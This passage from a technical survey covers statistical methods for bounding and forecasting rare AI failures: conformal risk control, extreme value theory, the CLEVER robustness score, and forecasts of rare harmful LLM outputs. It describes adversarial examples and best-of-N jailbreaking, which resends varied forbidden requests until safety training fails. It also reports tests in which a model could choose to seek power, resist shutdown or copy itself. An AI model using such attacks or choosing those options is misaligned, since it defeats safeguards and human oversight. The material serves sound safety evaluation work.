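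The proof resembles the argument about the copied assistant. For any question x and any absurd answer y, such as a dose of a kilogram, we can alter the distribution slightly so that, with a tiny probability ε, the question is x and the right answer is y. Then y is the right answer every time x comes up, so the method must include y in its range for x at least 1 − α of the time.

The n calibration examples contain the altered case with probability at most nε, so the method almost always receives the same data under both distributions and returns the same range. It must therefore include y under the original distribution with probability at least 1 − α − nε. Because this holds for every y and every ε > 0, the range must include any given answer with probability at least 1 − α.

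The theorem implies that any method giving the guarantee for every distribution returns useless ranges for all distributions in which inputs never repeat, including smooth, ordinary ones.

Typed questions can repeat, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the assistant, but the result is much the same in practice. If the developer calibrated each question separately, every question missing from the calibration set would get an infinite threshold. A useful guarantee for such a question, like a worst-case bound, needs an assumption that connects that question to the ones the developer tested.

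### Controlling an average loss

A yes-or-no measure of coverage ignores that some errors are worse than others. Conformal risk control replaces it with a loss between 0 and 1. Suppose the assistant lists the drugs that a patient shouldn't combine with a new prescription, and the loss is the share of dangerous combinations it leaves out. The developer can lengthen the list by adjusting a setting λ. A longer list never increases the loss, which the method requires.

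The developer raises λ until the average loss on the calibration set, R̂(λ), satisfies

R̂(λ) ≤ α − (1 − α)/n.

The expected loss on a new question is then at most α. The correction (1 − α)/n has the same effect as adding one imaginary example with the maximum loss of 1 and requiring the average over all n + 1 examples to be at most α. With 10,000 examples and a target of 1 percent, the average calibration loss must be at most 0.9901 percent.

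Because of the imaginary example, the developer must know the largest possible loss in advance, and the tests do not establish it. Suppose the loss is the size of an overdose in multiples of the safe maximum, with safe answers counted as zero, and the software prevents any dose above 40 times the maximum. After 10,000 tests without an overdose, the method gives a limit of 40/10,001, or about 0.004, on the average loss. If the software allowed doses up to 4,000 times the maximum, the same tests would give a limit of about 0.4.

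### The average of the worst outcomes

An average over all answers also dilutes a few terrible ones with millions of harmless ones. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, a measure from finance, averages only the worst outcomes, for example the worst 1 percent. Unlike a quantile, it depends on how bad those outcomes are. For both hypothetical assistants, the one-in-a-million quantile was 1.5 times the safe maximum. The average over the worst one in a million answers is 1.5 for A and 1.504 for B. The difference is tiny because B's fortyfold overdose accounts for only one in 10,000 of those answers.

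Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, use CVaR to limit toxic text. For each prompt, the language model writes several answers and an automatic scorer rates their toxicity. The system drops every answer that scores above a threshold and declines to respond if none is left. To set the threshold, the developer has people rate all the answers to a sample of calibration prompts. The loss for a prompt at a given threshold is the worst human rating among the answers kept. The developer then picks the highest threshold at which an upper confidence limit on the CVaR of this loss stays within the target, provided the limit also does so at every lower threshold.

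The guarantee applies to human ratings and holds even if the automatic scorer disagrees badly with people. A bad scorer leads to a stricter threshold and more refusals. The method does not require retraining the language model.

The main version of the confidence limit relies on a normal approximation that becomes exact only as the number of prompts grows. With 10,000 prompts, the worst 1 percent contains 100 prompts, which may be enough for the approximation, but the worst 0.01 percent contains only one, which is too few.

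Chen and colleagues also describe limits that hold for any number of prompts. One allows for an error of √(ln(2/β)/2n) in the position of every quantile, where 1 − β is the confidence level. For 10,000 prompts and 95 percent confidence, that is 1.36 percentage points. The worst 1 percent of prompts is smaller than this margin, so the limit on its average is the highest rating on the scale. For the worst 10 percent, the limit is informative, although it counts more than an eighth of those prompts as having the highest rating. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends conformal risk control to CVaR directly, again only for exchangeable data and losses that move in one direction as the setting changes.

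The same four researchers later dropped the assumption about how prompts arise. In *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) adjust the threshold after every answer according to how harmful that answer was, so someone or something has to rate every answer in deployment. They prove that the CVaR of the answers actually given exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by √T, where T is the number of answers. Comparable methods for ordinary averages achieve a bound of a constant divided by T.

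The constant grows quickly as the tail gets thinner. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, the constants in the proof allow an excess of about 0.01 over 10 million answers when the target concerns the worst 10 percent. For the worst 1 percent, the allowed excess is about 0.8, which is nearly the whole scale. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 66 billion answers. On ordinary data the method may do much better than its guarantee, but a developer can't rely on that to certify the worst 1 percent.

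## Extreme value theory: extrapolating from the largest observations

Conformal prediction uses only the ranks of the scores. With 10,000 tests, the strongest guarantee it can give is that at most 1 in 10,001 new answers will exceed a threshold on average, but the developer of the medicines assistant expects 10 million queries. Extreme value theory also uses the sizes of the scores. If the highest doses in the tests become rarer in a regular way as the dose increases, the developer can fit a curve to them and extend it to doses that no test produced.

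In exchange, the developer has to assume that the tail has the same form beyond the data as within it. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, point out that any guarantee beyond the data needs additional assumptions, because there is no information there. They consider the assumptions of extreme value theory mild, because most well-known distributions satisfy them.

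### Two limit theorems

The first theorem concerns the largest of n independent scores from one distribution. This maximum tends to grow with n, so we subtract one suitable number from it and divide by another, both depending on n. If the distribution of the rescaled maximum then settles down as n grows, and doesn't collapse to a single value, the limit must be

G(x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)),

apart from a change of location and scale. The theorem does for maxima what the central limit theorem does for averages, except that there are three types of limit instead of one bell curve. The tail index ξ determines the type:

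| Tail index | Type of limit | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| ξ < 0 | reverse Weibull | bounded: scores have a finite upper limit |
| ξ = 0 | Gumbel | thin: large scores become rare roughly exponentially, as in the normal distribution |
| ξ > 0 | Fréchet | heavy: the chance of exceeding x falls only like x^(−1/ξ) |

With a ξ of 0.5, for example, doubling a very large dose divides the chance of exceeding it by only four.

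The second theorem concerns every score above a high threshold u. Under the same conditions, the chance that such a score exceeds u by more than y is approximately

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ is a scale that depends on u, and ξ is the same number as before. (When ξ is 0, both formulas take their limiting forms, which for this one is e^(−y/σ).) This is the generalized Pareto distribution. When ξ is negative, it has an upper limit at u − σ/ξ.

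Suppose k of the n test scores exceed u. The developer estimates σ and ξ from these k excesses, usually by maximum likelihood, and then calculates the level that one answer in N will exceed:

u + (σ/ξ)((kN/n)^ξ − 1).

This formula allows N to be far larger than n. *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) uses such levels to estimate the longest running time expected over a model's next m queries.

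### A small change in ξ

Suppose 500 of the assistant's 10,000 answers recommended more than 60 percent of the safe maximum, and the highest dose recommended was 92 percent. We can then take 92 percent as the level that one answer in 10,000 exceeds. Tails with very different values of ξ can pass through both points. The table gives doses as multiples of the safe maximum.

| ξ | Exceeded by 1 answer in 10 million | Exceeded by 1 in a billion | Upper limit | Overdoses in 10 million answers |
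|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 8 |
| −0.1 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 90 |
| 0 | 1.28 | 1.51 | none | 210 |
| 0.1 | 1.61 | 2.41 | none | 330 |
| 0.2 | 2.26 | 4.97 | none | 440 |

Every row has far fewer overdoses than the 3,000 that the zero-failure bound allows, which makes the method attractive. The tests are the same, so the improvement comes entirely from the assumed shape of the tail.

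The rows also give different doses, and the tests may not show which is right. With k excesses, the standard error of the estimated ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k. For 500 excesses and a ξ near 0, the standard error is 0.045, so a 95 percent interval extends about 0.09 either way. A developer who estimates a ξ of 0 therefore can't rule out a one-in-10-million dose anywhere from about 1.1 to 1.6 times the safe maximum. With only the top 100 answers, the interval extends about 0.2 either way and includes every ξ in the table.

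### Finite thresholds

That interval allows for sampling error but not for error in the formula itself. The generalized Pareto law becomes exact only as the threshold approaches the upper end of the distribution, but raising the threshold leaves fewer scores to fit and makes the estimates noisier. If the threshold is too low, unremarkable scores distort the estimated shape. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews more than 40 procedures for choosing it.

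More data may not help much. Belzile and Davison drew ten million values from the top 10 percent of a normal distribution, for which the theoretical ξ is 0, and estimated a ξ of −0.123. Ten million values from the top 1 percent gave −0.088. A negative ξ implies an upper limit, which the normal distribution does not have. The fitted curves still followed the true one closely down to tail probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. But if 5 percent of answers exceed the threshold, a one-in-10-million answer is one in 500,000 among those that exceed it, well beyond that range.

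In theory, a developer could correct for this by estimating how quickly a distribution approaches its limit. Belzile and Davison report that the functions describing this rate are extremely difficult to estimate and seem impossible to exploit in practice. The conformal guarantee, by contrast, is valid for any number of tests.

### Failures with a separate cause

A more serious problem arises when the worst answers have a different cause from the merely high ones. Suppose the assistant recommends forty times the maximum safe dose for the one question in 100,000 that uses an obsolete unit. The 10,000 tests will probably include no such questions, in which case the developer fits exactly the same tail as for an assistant without the flaw. The fit might match the data very closely and put the one-in-10-million dose at 1.28 times the safe maximum, while the assistant tells about 100 patients in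 the deployment to take forty times the safe maximum.

The theorems still hold, because at a high enough threshold only the obsolete-unit answers would remain, and they would determine the limit. But with 10,000 tests, the developer has to set a lower threshold, where nearly all the excesses come from ordinary answers.

Climate scientists met a similar problem when a heatwave struck the Pacific Northwest in June 2021. *Explaining the unexplainable* (Zhang, Risser and colleagues, 2023) describes two earlier studies that had fitted extreme value distributions to the region's temperature records. The fits had negative tail indices and therefore upper limits. The hottest temperatures of 2021 exceeded those limits, so the fitted models had given them zero probability. When one of the studies added the 2021 temperatures to the data, the distributions no longer fitted at many weather stations, which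 suggested that these temperatures came from a different distribution than those of earlier years.

Zhang and colleagues did much better without using the 2021 data. They modelled all the stations together and included drought, greenhouse gases and ocean conditions. Their median estimates of the upper limits were above the observed highs at more than 96 percent of stations. This improvement required knowing what causes heat and how it spreads. A developer would need comparable knowledge about what makes an assistant fail.

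### CLEVER

The best-known use of extreme value theory on neural networks concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a score called CLEVER, which estimates the smallest change to an image that can cause such an error.

The classifier computes a score for every label and chooses the highest. Let g be the score of the chosen label minus the score of some other label, so that the other label can win only if g falls to zero. If g is 2 at the original image and never changes by more than 4 per unit of distance, no alteration smaller than 0.5 can bring it to zero. In general, the image is safe within a radius of

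min(g(x₀)/L, R),

where x₀ is the original image and L is the steepest slope of g anywhere within distance R of it.

This is a theorem if L is the true maximum. Finding the true maximum is infeasible by exhaustive search, because an image in the standard ImageNet collection consists of 150,528 numbers. CLEVER estimates it in four steps:

1. Draw 1,024 random points within distance 5 of the image and compute the slope of g at each.
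2. Record the steepest of these slopes.
3. Repeat this 500 times.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, the type with an upper limit, to the 500 recorded slopes, and use its upper limit as the estimate of L.

Weng and colleagues checked the fits with a standard goodness-of-fit test, which accepted the reverse Weibull distribution for at least 93 percent of images on every network. They also compared the scores with the results of attacks, because the true safe radius can't be larger than the distance at which an attack finds a misclassified image. On the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target, the average CLEVER score was 0.466. This was below the average change of 0.595 that the strongest attack needed, as it should be, and fairly close to it.

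For individual images, the score was sometimes too high. For 15 to 25 percent of images on Inception-v3, depending on the target label, it exceeded the distance at which this attack succeeded. On two other ImageNet networks, this happened for at most 4 percent of images. It never happened when Weng and colleagues measured distance by the largest change to any one pixel. They note that the excess was usually small, which matters if the score is used to compare networks. As a certificate, though, the score was wrong for those images, because a misclassified image lay inside the radius that was supposed to be safe.

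One possible cause is that the random points almost all fall far from the image. Almost all the volume of a ball in 150,528 dimensions is close to its surface, so practically every point drawn uniformly within distance 5 of the image is more than 4.99 away from it. The attack found its misclassified images about 0.6 away, and the fit would almost certainly include no slopes from a steep region there.

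The limit theorem may also not apply exactly. Weng and colleagues prove that in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the slope takes only finitely many values. With enough samples, the maximum equals the highest of those values, so its distribution collapses to a single value instead of approaching a reverse Weibull distribution. The fit may still be good in practice when the number of possible values is very large.

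### Goodfellow's staircase

In the same year, Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a network for which CLEVER fails completely. The construction works with any network that is easy to fool, and adds a first step that rounds each input pixel to one of 255 levels. Rounding barely changes the network's behavior, so it is still easy to fool. But as a function of the original pixels, its output is now flat nearly everywhere and changes only in sudden jumps. The slope is therefore zero at every randomly chosen point, and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust.

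CLEVER is intended only for functions whose maximum slope is finite, which excludes functions with jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a narrow, steep ramp. This makes the maximum slope finite, but random points still miss the ramps if the ramps are narrow enough. If the ramps take up one ten-trillionth of each step, CLEVER's 512,000 random points, each with 150,528 pixel values, together have less than a 1 percent chance of touching any ramp.

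The problem can also arise by accident. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and some network components can saturate until the computer rounds their slope to zero, in which case the user gets a good score with no warning. Goodfellow objects more generally that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." Attacks overestimate the safe radius when they fail to find the nearest misclassified image, and CLEVER was supposed to avoid this by estimating the radius from below. But the staircase makes CLEVER fail in the same way as attacks that follow slopes.

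### The reply

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) answered in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is a tool for a network's designers, who know whether the network rounds its inputs. The designers can keep the rounding when they compute the output but ignore it when they compute the slope. Since rounding hardly changes an image, the computed slope is close to that of the original network. Weng and colleagues also take slopes from the layer before the one most prone to saturation.

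Weng and colleagues tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with 100 images. With random target labels, the average score was 0.356 for the plain network, 0.262 with reduced colour precision, and 0.278 with JPEG compression. Neither transformation raised the score, so a designer using CLEVER this way would not have mistaken them for real protection. Weng and colleagues also derived a second score from the curvature of g. This score was higher than the original for some images and lower for others.

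The reply deals only with staircases that the designer knows about. It doesn't answer the objection about estimates and bounds, because training could produce a narrow steep region that the designer doesn't know about and so can't remove. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) agrees with Goodfellow, describing CLEVER as a statistical approximation with a soundness problem. The method is still used as an estimator, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) includes it among the ways to estimate steepest slopes.

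*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) applies the same idea to robots that plan with a learned model of their own motion. The method uses the reverse Weibull fit only if the fit passes a goodness-of-fit test, and it is designed to overestimate the slope. This safety margin covers ordinary sampling error, but not a region that no sample touched, where the function could be far steeper than anything in the data. The radius would be guaranteed only with a proven upper limit on the slope.

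### Tail shapes in language models

Two language models could have the same average toxicity, and even the same average over the worst tenth of their answers, but different tail indices. In a large deployment, the worst answers would then come from the model with the higher index. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) looked for such pairs among four openly available models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each model completed 30,000 prompts from a standard collection, and the Detoxify classifier rated the toxicity of every completion from 0 to 1.

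Zhou fixed the rules for accepting a difference before the main runs. The two models must have practically equal averages, both overall and over the worst tenth. Each model must have at least 500 excesses, the generalized Pareto distribution must fit them, and the estimates of ξ must stay stable when the threshold moves. The two values of ξ must differ by more than 0.10, and their confidence intervals must not overlap.

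Estimates of ξ can differ substantially by chance when there are few excesses. Zhou compared Qwen2.5-3B with the same model given inputs with random noise added. In a pilot run with 2,000 prompts per version, the estimates of ξ were 0.69 and 0.97, and both fits passed the goodness-of-fit test. But the pilot had only 100 excesses per version, so the difference of 0.28 had a standard error of about 0.26 and could easily have arisen by chance. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

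To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of Δ at the usual 5 percent significance level, each model needs at least

k ≥ 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(1 + ξ)²/Δ²

excesses. For a ξ near 0 and a Δ of 0.10, that is about 1,570 excesses, or 31,400 prompts if the threshold is set at the top 5 percent. The 500 excesses from the medicines assistant's tests would reliably reveal only differences of about 0.18 between two versions of the assistant. In the table of doses, raising ξ from 0 to 0.2 increased the one-in-10-million dose from 1.28 to 2.26 times the safe maximum.

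Even the large samples gave misleading estimates at first. On Detoxify's own scale, the four models had estimated tail indices between 0.9 and 1.2. These imply very heavy tails with no upper limit, although a Detoxify score can't exceed 1. Three of the four fits failed the goodness-of-fit test. At a higher threshold, the estimate for the model Mistral-Nemo fell to −1.01, because many of its toxic completions scored just below 1. Zhou then converted each score s to log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. With the threshold at the top 1 percent, all four fits passed the test, and the estimates lay between −0.18 and 0, which no longer implied heavy tails.

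The tail index thus depends on the scale as well as on the model. If the doses had a heavy tail with a ξ of 0.5, their logarithms would have a thin tail with a ξ of 0, even though patients would receive the same doses. Doses have a natural scale, since twice the safe maximum means the same thing for every answer, but toxicity scores do not. A thin tail on the transformed toxicity scale is therefore not by itself evidence that the worst completions are mild.

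The choice of threshold could also have produced a false discovery. Zhou compared the models at five thresholds on the transformed scale. At one of them, the difference between Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B was 0.139 and met every condition except stability across neighbouring thresholds. An evaluator who had tried only that threshold, or tried all five and reported the best result, could have published the difference.

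No pair passed. This is weak evidence that the models' tails are alike, because only one pair had averages close enough to compare. That pair's estimates differed by 0.095 at the final threshold, and the rules detect a true difference of 0.10 less than half the time. Zhou concludes only that extreme value theory revealed nothing useful in this setting, not that it is unsuitable for language models.

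Zhou also scored the same completions by how improbable their wording was according to Qwen2.5-3B, one of the four models. This scale has no upper limit, yet the generalized Pareto distribution failed to fit any model's scores. The most improbable completions included fragments of computer code, website boilerplate and formatting debris. The tail mixed several kinds of text with different causes, and no single curve described it. The mixture was visible because every kind was common enough to appear in the sample. If one kind had occurred only once in a million completions, the fit could have looked perfect.

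## Forecasting rare language model behaviour at deployment scale

Jones and colleagues extrapolate how likely the worst queries are to produce one particular bad behaviour, whereas fitting a tail to doses or toxicity scores extrapolates how bad the worst answers will be. They want to warn a developer before the first failure, even if every answer in the evaluation was safe. Direct measurement can't provide that warning. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that even OpenAI's simulations of deployment lose resolution once a behaviour is rare enough.

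### More than a pass or a fail

When the medicines assistant answers a question safely once, its chance of recommending an overdose on that question might be 1 in 50 or 1 in a billion. Ten thousand safe answers are all the same result, so they contain no trend to extrapolate. The chance of failure on a question, called its elicitation probability, is informative even when no failure occurs. A developer who knows this probability for every test question can rank the questions and see how quickly the highest probability rises as the sample grows.

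Jones and colleagues measure the probability that a model gives a harmful answer in several ways. The method that needs the least computation is to choose one harmful sentence in advance and compute the probability that the model writes exactly that sentence. This takes a single pass through the model but misses every other wording. They also compute the probability of one revealing keyword, given the start of the sentence. The most realistic measure is the share of harmful answers among many sampled ones, but it takes a lot of computation, and a hundred samples are too few to distinguish a probability of 1 in 10,000 from zero.

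### Extending a straight line

Elicitation probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a straight line fitted to them would eventually pass 1. The Gumbel-tail method therefore converts each probability p to a score

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score can be any number, and every score converts back to a valid probability through p = exp(−e^(−ψ)).

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that for high scores

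log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. The developer takes the ten highest scores among m evaluation queries, treats the i-th highest as the score that a fraction i/(m + 1) of queries reach, and fits a and b by least squares. To find the score Q that one query in n exceeds, set S to 1/n. Then log(1/n) = aQ + b, which gives

Q = −(log n + b)/a.

(The paper prints this formula with the wrong sign on b.)

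Suppose the developer measures 1,000 of the assistant's test questions. The one-in-100 question has an elicitation probability of 0.06 percent and the one-in-1,000 question has 1.1 percent, so their scores are about −2 and −1.5. For simplicity, we can draw the line through these two points instead of fitting ten. This gives a = −4.6 and b = −13.8, so each tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.5 to the score.

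| Rarity of the question | Score | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | 0 | 37% | forecast |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.5 | 55% | forecast |

The forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the one-in-1,000 question had an elicitation probability of 0.5 percent instead of 1.1 percent, the forecast for the one-in-100,000 question would drop from 19 to 7 percent.

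In extreme value theory, a straight line corresponds to a tail index of 0 for the scores. Jones and colleagues assume this value instead of estimating it, partly by analogy with the power laws that describe how a model's average loss falls during training. An estimate from only ten scores would have a standard error of about 0.3, and Zhou had found estimates from a hundred scores unreliable. But if the true tail bends, the method will still extrapolate in a straight line.

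### Three measures of deployment risk

The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the queries in a deployment. The method forecasts it with the one-in-n quantile. For the assistant's 10 million queries, this quantile is 55 percent.

The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 50 percent, the line gives about one question in 5.4 million, so the deployment should include about two questions that produce an overdose more often than not.

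The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once. It depends on ordinary queries as well as extreme ones, so Jones and colleagues simulate it, using measured probabilities for most queries and the line for the rest. If the same line described all the assistant's questions, about 620 of the 10 million answers would recommend an overdose, and the aggregate risk would be almost 100 percent. About 70 percent of those recommendations would come from questions with elicitation probabilities of only 0.06 to 6.6 percent. The assistant would still have a 54 percent chance of passing all of 10,000 random tests.

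### Tests on Claude models

The main experiments concerned requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Jones and colleagues then measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models were to give a particular harmful answer. They made forecasts from evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with what happened on separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

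For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the evaluation scores, not just the top ten. They call this the log-normal method because it assumes −log p is log-normal. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency (keyword probabilities) | 0.8 | 3.7 |
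| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, which is large for a safety decision. 72 percent of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were wrong by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34 percent of cases, against 72 percent for the log-normal method. Going from 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries reduced the Gumbel-tail method's error by 0.68, compared with 0.08 for the log-normal method.

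The probability of one fixed sentence is a poor substitute for the probability of harmful help in any wording. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the keyword. Their worst-query forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the worst evaluation query. When no evaluation query reached 50 percent but some deployment query did, the method predicted this three times out of four.

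Another experiment used ordinary work instead of attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received 100,000 different system prompts for jobs in fields such as sales and medicine, then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of its highest probability of choosing such an option were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. When no evaluation prompt had made the bad option the more likely choice, the errors were 14 and 18 points, so the advantage was smaller in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. The two methods were about equally accurate on averages over ten questions.

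Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to plan red teaming. With a fixed budget, a red team can generate many attack queries with a cheaper model or fewer with a better one. Choosing between them by forecast would have identified the more effective option in 63 percent of 223 comparisons, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the option that won more often. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time.

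The worst-query tests covered deployments up to 900 times as large as the evaluation. The medicines assistant goes from 10,000 test queries to 10 million deployment queries, a factor of 1,000, which is just outside that range. In every test, evaluation and deployment queries came from the same source, and nobody adapted their queries to the model's answers. The method doesn't provide a confidence interval.

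### Real user prompts

Queries that one model writes from one set of instructions tend to be less varied than those of real users. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The unwanted behaviour was starting the response with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst-query risk was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast for Qwen3-0.6B was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only eight times as large as the evaluation set.

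They trace the errors to separate causes, one of which is noise in the top ten scores. This noise usually makes the forecast too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 score, but its rarity, averaged on a log scale, is closer to one in 1,800. The fitted line therefore makes scores rise too quickly with rarity, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates.

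Curvature can also bias the forecast, which is too low if scores rise faster with rarity than a straight line and too high if they rise more slowly. A larger evaluation doesn't necessarily remove this bias. For Qwen3-0.6B, forecasts were on average too low when extrapolating from 1,000 toxic prompts to 10,000, and too high when extrapolating from 25,000 to 250,000.

The forecast can also fail because the evaluation misses a rare kind of query, as the 10,000 tests probably miss the obsolete-unit questions. If the line forecasts a worst-query risk of one in a million but those questions always produce an overdose, the forecast is too low by a factor of a million, and fitting the line better would not help.

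Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, then train the model to reduce the error in forecasting from the small set to the large one. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this training cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. A milder form of training, meant to change the model as little as possible, cut it by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts.

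An accurate forecast doesn't make a model safe. Training without a safeguard against raising the risk improved the forecasts but increased the highest probability of leaking the password from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. The new test prompts were also only of the kinds used in training, so the method offers no protection against a kind of question that nobody thought to include.

Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with efficient estimates of the probability of any harmful answer. They collected 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests, used 30 percent of them to predict the worst-query risk on the other 70 percent, and found close agreement. This was easier than forecasting a large deployment because they split the rewordings at random, so almost every request had some rewordings in the 30 percent used for prediction. They also based their predictions directly on the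 observed distribution, a method that can't predict a query worse than any already measured.

Similar queries can carry very different risks. For one request, the model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording, but a 19 percent chance for one of 25 ordinary rewordings. A developer who measures only one wording of each question can miss most of the risk.

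### Many attempts at the same query

Aggregate risk assumes that the model answers each query once, but someone who wants a harmful answer can try again. A question with an elicitation probability of 0.06 percent has about a 45 percent chance of producing at least one answer with an overdose in 1,000 attempts. Best-of-N jailbreaking exploits this by sending a model many variations of a forbidden request until one gets past its safety training.

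If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability θ, the probability that all N attempts fail is (1 − θ)ᴺ, which falls exponentially with N. When θ varies across requests, those with high θ tend to succeed early and those with low θ are left, so the share of requests with no successful attempt falls more slowly.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that θ varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(α−1)(1 − θ)^(β−1). (Here α and β describe the shape of the distribution and have nothing to do with error rates.) Multiplying this density by (1 − θ)ᴺ only changes its second exponent, so the average has an exact formula:

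unbroken share = Γ(α + β)Γ(β + N) / (Γ(β)Γ(α + β + N)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When N is large, Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N) is close to N^(−α), so the unbroken share falls as a power of N. Intuitively, the requests that survive N attempts are mostly those with θ below about 1/N, and near zero a Beta distribution puts a share proportional to x^α below any small x.

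The developer estimates α from the number of successes per request in n attempts and then scales up the unbroken share already observed:

unbroken share after N attempts = (unbroken share after n attempts) × (n/N)^α.

If 40 percent of requests survive 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16 percent should survive 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests with three attack methods, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they used the Beta forecast to predict the share broken within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler forecast had an average error of 12.04 points. It uses each request's observed success rate as its θ, so it treats a request not broken in 100 attempts as unbreakable. In one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to letters and capitalization broke 92.6 percent of requests within 1,000 attempts. The Beta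 forecast was 89.4 percent and the simpler one was 77.2 percent.

A developer who tests each request only once can also misjudge which attack is more dangerous. On the first attempt, the random changes succeeded on fewer requests than a model trained to write attacks, but after 15 attempts they had succeeded on more.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the exponent is fixed. In attacks with up to 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests, the exponent rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to above 2 after several hundred. Biroli explains this by assuming that log θ is normally distributed. Extremely resistant requests are then rarer than if θ followed a Beta distribution, and the unbroken share falls faster and faster. Forecasts from 100 attempts under this assumption missed the unbroken share by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta forecast missed by a factor of 1.7 for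 one language model and 1.9 for another.

A fixed exponent therefore tends to understate how many requests a persistent attacker will break. Nine of the twelve forecasts by Feng and colleagues were too low, though mostly by a little, which fits this pattern. At the largest numbers of attempts, the unbroken share in Biroli's data fell exponentially. Biroli attributes this to the small set of requests, because once only the hardest request is left, the curve follows that request's (1 − θ)ᴺ.

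The absolute rates of harm in these experiments are less reliable than the shapes of the curves. When people checked a sample of answers from one model, they agreed with only 14 percent of the main judge's verdicts of harm. Repeating the analysis with stricter judges changed the fitted numbers, but Biroli's model still extrapolated more accurately than the Beta distribution.

### A track record instead of a confidence level

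For any assistant, the zero-failure bound is wrong for at most 5 percent of random samples. Nobody has proved a comparable guarantee for the Gumbel-tail method, and its error rate varies with the model and the prompts. It underestimated the worst-query risk in about a third of the tests on Claude and for every model on the toxic prompts. Feng and colleagues calculate confidence intervals, but these account only for sampling error in α and assume that the Beta distribution is correct.

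A developer could try to turn past forecasting errors into a guarantee with conformal prediction. If the developer had forecast the worst-query risks of 19 earlier models and later learned the true values, they could raise the next forecast by the largest underestimate among the 19. The raised forecast would be at least as high as the true risk with at least 95 percent probability, provided that the new model and its deployment were exchangeable with the earlier ones. That assumption is hard to defend when each model differs deliberately from its predecessors. The method also requires measuring the true risk of large deployments, which forecasting was supposed to avoid.

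The forecasts are more useful for deciding what to investigate. If the line for the medicines assistant implies a 55 percent chance of an overdose on some question, the developer has reason to examine the highest-scoring questions before release, even after 10,000 clean tests. Jones and colleagues also suggest monitoring elicitation probabilities during deployment. The developer could then compare each new maximum with the forecast and refit the line before relying on it for the next million queries.

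## Estimating rare failures with access to the model

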